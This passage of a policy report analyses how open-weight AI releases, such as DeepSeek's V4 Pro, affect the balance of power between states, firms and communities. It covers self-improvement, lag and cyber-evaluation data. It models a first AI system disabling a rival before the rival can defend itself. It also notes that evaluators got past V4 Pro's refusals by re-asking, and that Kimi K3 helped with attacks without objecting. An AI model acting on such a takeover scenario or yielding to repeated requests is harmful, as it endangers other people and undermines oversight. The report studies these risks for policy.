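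These percentages mostly reflect the ranges Sytsma chose. He let the rate at which the quality gap compounds vary from −0.3 to +0.5, so in about five runs out of eight he assumed that the leader's better AI helps it improve AI faster than the follower can catch up. Roughly 78 per cent of those runs ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 to 6 per cent of the rest. For anyone who doubts that AI will improve itself in this way, the relevant figure is therefore 5 to 6 per cent, not the overall 51 per cent.

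Whether a follower can safely wait also depends on whether AI can improve itself. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower does nothing until the leader is five times richer, and then tries to restrict the leader's supply of advanced chips and its expansion of data centres. The harshest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 per cent of the cases with it.

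In Sytsma's model, catching up never gets easier as the gap widens, even though a country that is far behind has more to copy. He notes that if the model allowed for this, fewer leads would grow, and some that now grow without limit would be very large but finite. He also assumes that AI can do every job and that its owners can control it.

### Whether the follower has time to defend itself

An economic lead takes years to become overwhelming, but a leader with a new weapon might not wait. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the case in which the first very capable AI system tries to disable the second permanently before it can protect itself. The first system needs some time to prepare its attack. The second appears after a lag and then needs time to prepare its defence. The first prevails if

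attack time < lag + defence time.

The time that the systems take to develop drops out of the comparison, as long as it is the same for both.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work through two cases, treating each time as an average with some uncertainty around it. They give no units, so this report uses days. If the lag is 60 days, the attack takes 6 and the defence takes 3, the first system is almost certain to prevail. If the lag is 15 days, the attack takes 30 and the defence takes 3, its chance of prevailing is about 0.3 per cent. They also show that someone with only rough beliefs can use the model. For example, a person who expects the lag to be months and the other two times to be days might put the chance of a single winner at 92 per cent or more.

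The inequality implies that several powers survive only if the lag is shorter than the attack time minus the defence time. In this model, then, an open release of weights preserves them only if it brings the lag below that difference, which is 27 days in the second case. The table changes only the lag and keeps that case's attack time, defence time and uncertainties.

| Lag | Chance that the first system prevails |
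|---|---|
| 60 days | Almost 100% |
| 34 days | 95% |
| 27 days | 50% |
| 20 days | 5% |
| 15 days | 0.3% |

A release that cut the lag from 60 days to 34 would hardly help, but cutting it by another two weeks would remove most of the danger. In the first case, attack takes only 3 days longer than defence, so followers would need the leader's best model almost at once. If defence takes longer than attack, no release is early enough.

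A release can also change the attack time and the defence time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss the search for security holes in computer networks, where an attacker needs only one hole that the defender missed. Attackers do well when both sides make a small effort, but a defender who makes a large enough effort may find nearly all the holes first. A published model that is good at finding holes could therefore shorten the attack time at first and the defence time later.

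It could also increase the number of capable systems. The leader would then have to defeat all of them and couldn't be sure it was first, so it would have more reason to defend itself than to attack.

The attack time also depends on the target. If Fearon is right about submarines and hidden warheads, an attack that disarms a nuclear power might take many years to prepare, so such a power could safely be a year behind in AI. An attack on a country that relies on ordinary computer networks and a small army might take only weeks to prepare.

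### How far behind the followers are

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. A little over four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which did about as well as o1 on several reasoning tests. In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That December, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to eight months.

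Those estimates are about a year old, and they measure the lag behind models that customers could already use. If a company uses a better model privately for three months before selling it, the real lag is three months longer. Open models may also look closer to the best models on well-known tests than they are in unfamiliar work, since developers can train for the tests.

Computing power gives another way to estimate the lag. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability to about a third every year, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Together, these let a developer do roughly ten times as much each year as the year before.

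By Segal's figures, China has a fifth as much GPU cluster performance as the United States. If both countries improve at these rates, and China learns American methods immediately, it will reach today's American level in a little over eight months. A country with 1 per cent of the world total would need nearly two years. These lags stay constant as long as everyone keeps growing at the same rate, as do the shares in the first example.

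The followers may do better than this, because they needn't repeat all of the leader's work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not feed directly into a product. A follower that knew which experiments had succeeded could skip many of the failures. So for a country that has data centres and wants to train its own next model, published methods may be more useful than published weights.

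A lag of a few months also matters more when progress is fast. If the leader can do ten times as much each year, a six-month lag is about a threefold difference. If progress became four times as fast, the same lag would be a hundredfold difference. Followers could stay six months behind and still become much weaker relative to the leader.

### Whether AI research already feeds on itself

Davidson's argument and most of Sytsma's large gaps depend on progress speeding itself up. Cunningham and colleagues describe the feedback loop this would require in AI research, in which better methods produce more capable AI, which does more of the research and finds still better methods. But ideas usually get harder to find as the easy improvements run out, which works against this loop.

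The feedback loop between AI capability and AI research produces a *self-sustaining acceleration* if progress keeps speeding up even when the number of researchers and chips stays the same. Whether this happens depends on the product of three quantities: how much methods improve with extra research effort, how much capability increases with better methods, and how much research effort grows as AI becomes more capable. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. Even AI that can do all of the research might not be enough if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

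Capability is hard to measure, so Cunningham and colleagues use an index from Epoch AI that combines many tests. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, or about 60 per cent of what is needed. Very roughly, each improvement leads to another six tenths as large, so the total, including the original improvement, levels off at two and a half times the original.

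They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They also think the figure has been rising lately, and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

It could also cross the threshold and fall back. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. The computing power needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training as a whole is only about twice as efficient, and improving the same process further would save almost nothing. Shortages of data, of chips for experiments or of people with good judgement could stop a burst of progress in the same way.

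AI might also get much better at improving AI without getting much better at anything else. Checking whether a program runs faster is much easier than checking whether a business plan is sound. AI research could then accelerate while the economy did not, and a company could be far ahead in AI research without its country's economy outgrowing others in the way Forethought's essay describes.

Even a strong self-improvement loop widens the leader's lead only if the leader keeps the gains to itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) extends the idea to several developers who learn from each other. For example, if each improvement at three equal laboratories leads to further improvements 0.6 times as large at the same laboratory, progress at each would die down on its own. But if each improvement also leads to improvements 0.3 times as large at each of the other two,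 the total is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.2, which is above 1, so progress at all three accelerates.

Burtsev simulates a few such worlds with made-up numbers. When three laboratories are secretive, the gaps between them gradually widen, and getting from AGI to superintelligence takes about 6.1 years. When three laboratories share a great deal, it takes 2.8 years, even though he assumes they put in less effort. Sharing may therefore keep developers closer together while speeding up AI progress. It would help less for a country that can use the shared improvements but has no laboratory to build on them.

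### What would settle the question

The companies have most of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues list what the companies could publish without revealing much: how fast their methods are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI systems, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. There is currently no public data on how much computing power the companies use to run AI systems that do research. A leading company may not want its rivals to know any of this, so governments might have to ask for it in confidence.

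Outsiders can measure the lag by giving new open models tests that the models' developers have never seen. They would then need to compare it with how fast the frontier is advancing. If both held steady, that would support the view that balances will last and make Buterin's proposal to mandate diffusion less urgent.

The attack and defence times are much harder to find out. Exercises can show how quickly a country repairs its networks, but they can't show how long it would take to defeat a great power permanently. Evidence on growth may also arrive late because, as Burtsev points out, AI research can start to amplify itself before anyone notices progress speeding up.

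## One open release judged under each meaning

DeepSeek published a preview of V4 Pro, its largest model, on 24 April 2026 and the finished version on 13 August. It released the preview's weights under the MIT licence (DeepSeek, 2026), which lets people use, change and sell copies provided they keep the licence text with them. The August version has the same licence. Customers who use DeepSeek's own servers have to accept the company's terms of service instead.

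### Size, price and sellers

V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may use different parameters. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), most of the parameters take up half a byte each, so the model needs at least 800 gigabytes. That would fill the memory of 25 good home graphics cards, but it fits on one data-centre server with eight of Nvidia's H200 or B200 chips. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran the preview on both kinds of chip. Such a server probably costs a few hundred thousand dollars, which a ministry could easily afford but a village would struggle to pay.

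DeepSeek trained the model on 33 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, the main training run took about 9.7 trillion trillion operations, only about one and a half times as many as Switzerland's Apertus. A middle power could therefore probably afford that run, though not necessarily the earlier experiments. The technical report also describes many of DeepSeek's methods, such as training separate models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then training a single model to imitate them all. The report may be more useful than the weights to a country that wants to build its own successor.

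The price has changed several times. CAISI recorded a launch price of $3.48 per million output tokens. DeepSeek then cut it to $0.87 and announced in May that the discount would be permanent. In August it raised the price to $3.96 at peak hours and half that at other times, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists peak hours that roughly match office hours in China.

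Other companies can sell access to the model too. On 3 October *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 21 sellers, including DeepSeek, the US companies Cloudflare and CoreWeave, and Alibaba and Baidu in China. The list doesn't show who their customers are. It also doesn't show who runs a private copy, since nobody has to report a download.

DeepSeek has since released V4.1 Flash, a smaller open model with 552 billion parameters. Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* describes it as cheap and capable but prone to making things up. In late November, DeepSeek's list of releases still had no newer Pro model.

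### Cyber capabilities and safeguards

Britain's AI Security Institute tested the preview for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, V4 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. The institute also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. V4 Pro did worse on this test than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model released seven months before V4 Pro. Another Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, beat V4 Pro on both tests. The simulated network had no defenders, so these results may overstate what the models could do to a well-protected company.

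DeepSeek thinks the V4 Pro preview trailed the best closed models by three to six months in reasoning. CAISI put the lag at about eight months across five fields. It also found that V4 Pro looked better on the tests DeepSeek had chosen than on CAISI's own tests, some of which were not public.

The August version may be considerably more dangerous than the preview. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) reports that the preview scored 52.7 on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, and the finished model scored 83.3. Fable 5, one of the two Anthropic models that the US government put under export controls in June, scored 83.1. CAISI's experience with the preview is a reason to be cautious about that comparison, but AISI's July results cover only the preview, so they can't be used to determine how dangerous the August version is.

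V4 Pro has few safeguards. It sometimes refused AISI's tasks, mostly those that involved working out how a program works without its source code, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. DeepSeek's model card describes no safety tests, and NVIDIA leaves users to add their own guardrails.

### Twelve verdicts

The table compares what happened with a hypothetical world in which DeepSeek offered V4 Pro only on its own servers and other companies' model releases were unchanged. The verdicts are this report's own inferences. For actors without armies, "war" means large-scale attacks, including those that could draw states into a war.

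| Meaning | Pole | Verdict | Reason | What would reverse or settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival of powers | States | Helps | A middle power can run the model on its own servers without permission from Beijing or Washington. | Evidence that the great powers, with far more chips, gain more military strength from it than middle powers do |
| | Firms | Helps | Twenty other companies can sell the model, and a start-up can build on a copy that no supplier can withdraw. | Cheap open models driving so many developers out of business that only one or two remain |
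| | Communities | Little effect | A university can host a copy for a community, but the copy doesn't protect anyone from the government. | A community that its government had cut off from hosted models carrying on with its own copy |
| | Individuals | Little effect | Hardly anyone can run it at home, and someone who can still has to obey the police. | A home version good enough to help people evade a government that is looking for them |
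| Absence of major war | States | Little effect | The United States already had better models, and China's government could presumably use V4 Pro whether or not DeepSeek published it. | A state using the model to disable a rival's forces in a way it could not have managed otherwise |
| | Firms | Little effect | The strongest companies had models at least as good, and governments punish companies that attack each other. | A company attacking a foreign competitor with it, and the two governments taking sides |
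| | Communities | Unclear | A militant group can use it to attack another country's networks, but the people who run those networks can use it too. | Data on whether successful attacks rise or fall after such releases |
| | Individuals | Harms | More people can attempt serious attacks with no company watching, and a government may blame another state for the result. | Defenders using the model to fix security holes faster than attackers find them |
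| Plurality of values | States | Helps | A government can retrain the model to suit its own languages and laws. | Retrained versions keeping DeepSeek's answers on disputed questions |
| | Firms | Unclear | Companies can make very different products from it, but a good free model may lead many of them to build on the same one. | Tests of whether those products give different answers about values |
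| | Communities | Helps | A community can have its values trained into a copy and keep that copy for good, if somebody pays for the servers. | Retraining costing so much that almost no community does it |
| | Individuals | Little effect | Most people will take the default answers, as they do with other chatbots. | Many people retraining smaller versions for themselves |

### Where the verdicts conflict

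An open release gives the same weights to a health ministry in a middle power and a gang that extorts money from hospitals. Even if the model is too large for the gang's own computers, the gang can rent a server by the hour and run it there. Someone who cares most about the survival of powers will think mainly about the ministry, while someone more concerned with avoiding war will think about a conflict the gang might set off.

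To settle the argument, they would have to estimate how much the release would save and how much it would add to the risk of a serious attack. As a rough example, suppose twenty middle powers each have a 5 per cent chance a year of losing a foreign AI supplier, and a private copy would save each of them $2 billion if that happened. The copies would then save an average of $2 billion a year in total. If the release makes another attack like NotPetya more likely, costing $10 billion each time, the release is still worthwhile as long as it adds less than 20 percentage points to the yearly chance. If the attack could start a war that costs $1 trillion, the limit falls to 0.2 percentage points. So the two people could agree about how many gangs will use the model and how often they will succeed, and still disagree about the release because only one of them thinks the worst attack could lead to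 a war.

The ministry's benefit also shrinks faster than the gang's. DeepSeek replaced the preview in less than four months, and the new version scored 62.7 on DeepSWE, a programming test, up from 12.8. A ministry still using the preview in September had a much worse model than the one available. The gang only needs a model good enough to break into the worst-protected hospital it can find, and some hospitals take years to update their software. This is a reason to judge a release by its effects over several years, because the weights will still be in circulation when few ministries want them.

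It is fairer to judge the practice of releasing such models than to judge V4 Pro alone, because a gang without V4 Pro could use another one. GLM-5.2 was better at cyberattacks than the preview, and AISI and CAISI later found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was better still. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting. DeepSeek could therefore argue that its release made little difference to the gang. The companies behind the other two models could argue the same, but if all three had kept their weights private, gangs would have had much less to work with.

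The same reasoning reduces the credit DeepSeek deserves, since a third free model adds less to a ministry's independence than the first did. It still helps, because the ministry will want another model next year and any of the three developers might stop publishing. Investors were already nervous about the competition. When DeepSeek launched V4.1 Flash at a steep discount in September, shares in several Chinese rivals plummeted, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*. If low prices eventually ruin those rivals, the table's entry for firms will have to change.

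People who care about plurality of values can disagree about the release, because it lets a few determined groups have a model with different values but also gives one company's defaults a much larger audience. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported censorship in DeepSeek's earlier models. If V4 Pro has inherited some of it, a group of Tibetan exiles could not change the answers about Tibet it got from DeepSeek's own servers. With the weights, the group could have the model retrained, but retraining usually takes much more memory than running a model, so the exiles would need help from a university or a sympathetic company. Other companies are also selling copies worldwide, and many of their customers will get DeepSeek's original answers without knowing where they came from.

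### Servers only, delayed release and tiers

DeepSeek could have kept the weights and sold access from its own servers, or published them after a fixed delay. It could also have followed the proposal in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) to decide case by case how widely to share a model. The table gives this report's own view of how each option would have done.

| Option | Survival of powers | Absence of major war | Plurality of values |
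|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at launch | Best for everyone except the developer's own state | Worst, because nobody can monitor or recall copies | Good, but spreads one company's defaults quickly |
| Weights after six months | Good if progress is slow, poor if it is fast | Better, if defenders use the time | Nearly as good, since a community can adapt an older model |
| Tiers | Depends on who passes the checks | Best, if all developers take part and copies don't leak | Poor for groups that the examiners distrust |
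| Servers only | Worst, because the developer and its government can cut people off | Good, if the developer watches for misuse and stops it | Worst, because only the developer can change the model's values |

**Servers only.** In October 2026 DeepSeek's servers were unreachable for about five hours, and The Straits Times reported that such disruptions had become more common. Customers who needed V4 Pro that day could use another seller because DeepSeek had released the weights. Otherwise, they would have had to wait or rewrite their software for a different model.

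The open weights gave customers less protection from the August price rise. The cheapest seller listed in October charged $1.48, compared with the old price of $0.87, and eight charged exactly DeepSeek's peak price of $3.96. Competition limits how much a developer can charge for an open model, but someone still has to pay for the chips, and the old price had apparently depended on DeepSeek subsidising it.

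If DeepSeek had kept the model on its own servers, it would also have kept its options for detecting and stopping misuse. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. But a company that has these options may not use them well, and a model that complies with a refused request when someone repeats it would need much better monitoring to be safe on anyone's servers. Foreign governments would also have had to trust a Chinese company with whatever their officials typed into the model.

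**A fixed delay.** Suppose DeepSeek had sold access to V4 Pro in April and published the weights in October. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix their systems before everyone else has similar tools. On AISI's short tasks, that gap was five months for V4 Pro. A six-month delay would have made it eleven, though the extra time helps only if defenders use it.

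The ministry would have had to accept an older model in exchange for this. If the leading developers can do ten times as much each year as the year before, a five-month lag puts a follower behind by a factor of about 2.6, and an eleven-month lag by a factor of about 8. A community that mostly wants a model that works in its language and respects its customs would mind the lag much less. People who define stability as a plurality of values may therefore be quite happy with delayed release, at least while their communities don't have to compete with others that have the newest AI.

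A promise to publish later is also easy to break. DeepSeek, for example, ended a discount it had called permanent after about three months. The developer could make the promise more believable by giving the weights to a third party with instructions to publish them on a fixed date. But the third party might then have to publish the model even if someone had since discovered that it could help people make a biological weapon.

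Özcan and colleagues want tests to decide how open a model should be. Most models could stay free to download. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable for science, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved researchers. Others could experiment with it in a *sandbox*, without getting the weights. If no form of release was safe enough, the developer would keep the model to itself. Government safety institutes would lead in setting the thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity.

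The two versions of V4 Pro might have ended up in different tiers. The preview was well behind the best closed models on AISI's attack simulation, so a reasonable threshold might have let it through. The August version would have needed new tests, and if they had confirmed the CyberGym score DeepSeek reported, the examiners might have kept it from the general public. Under a fixed delay or a promise always to publish, such a change would make no difference to the release.

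The scheme works only if the developers with the most capable open models join it. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic warned in 2025 that its Opus 4 model might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek's open R1 did better on general tests. Those tests didn't measure the weapons risk, but the example shows how little one company's caution achieves if another publishes a similar model. Rules that bound only American and European companies would not have covered V4 Pro.

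If stability means the survival of powers, most depends on who passes the checks. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may eventually be too dangerous for any tier, which could leave most of the world without them. For the restricted tier they mention researchers, but ministries, hospitals and power companies most need independence from foreign suppliers. A Chinese examiner would be unlikely to approve Tibetan exiles, and other governments also have dissidents they would rather not help.

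A longer list of approved recipients would help with this, but the weights could leak from any of them. If each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 18 per cent with twenty recipients and 87 per cent with two hundred. After a leak, the model is as open as V4 Pro, but people who obey the rules may be the last to get it.
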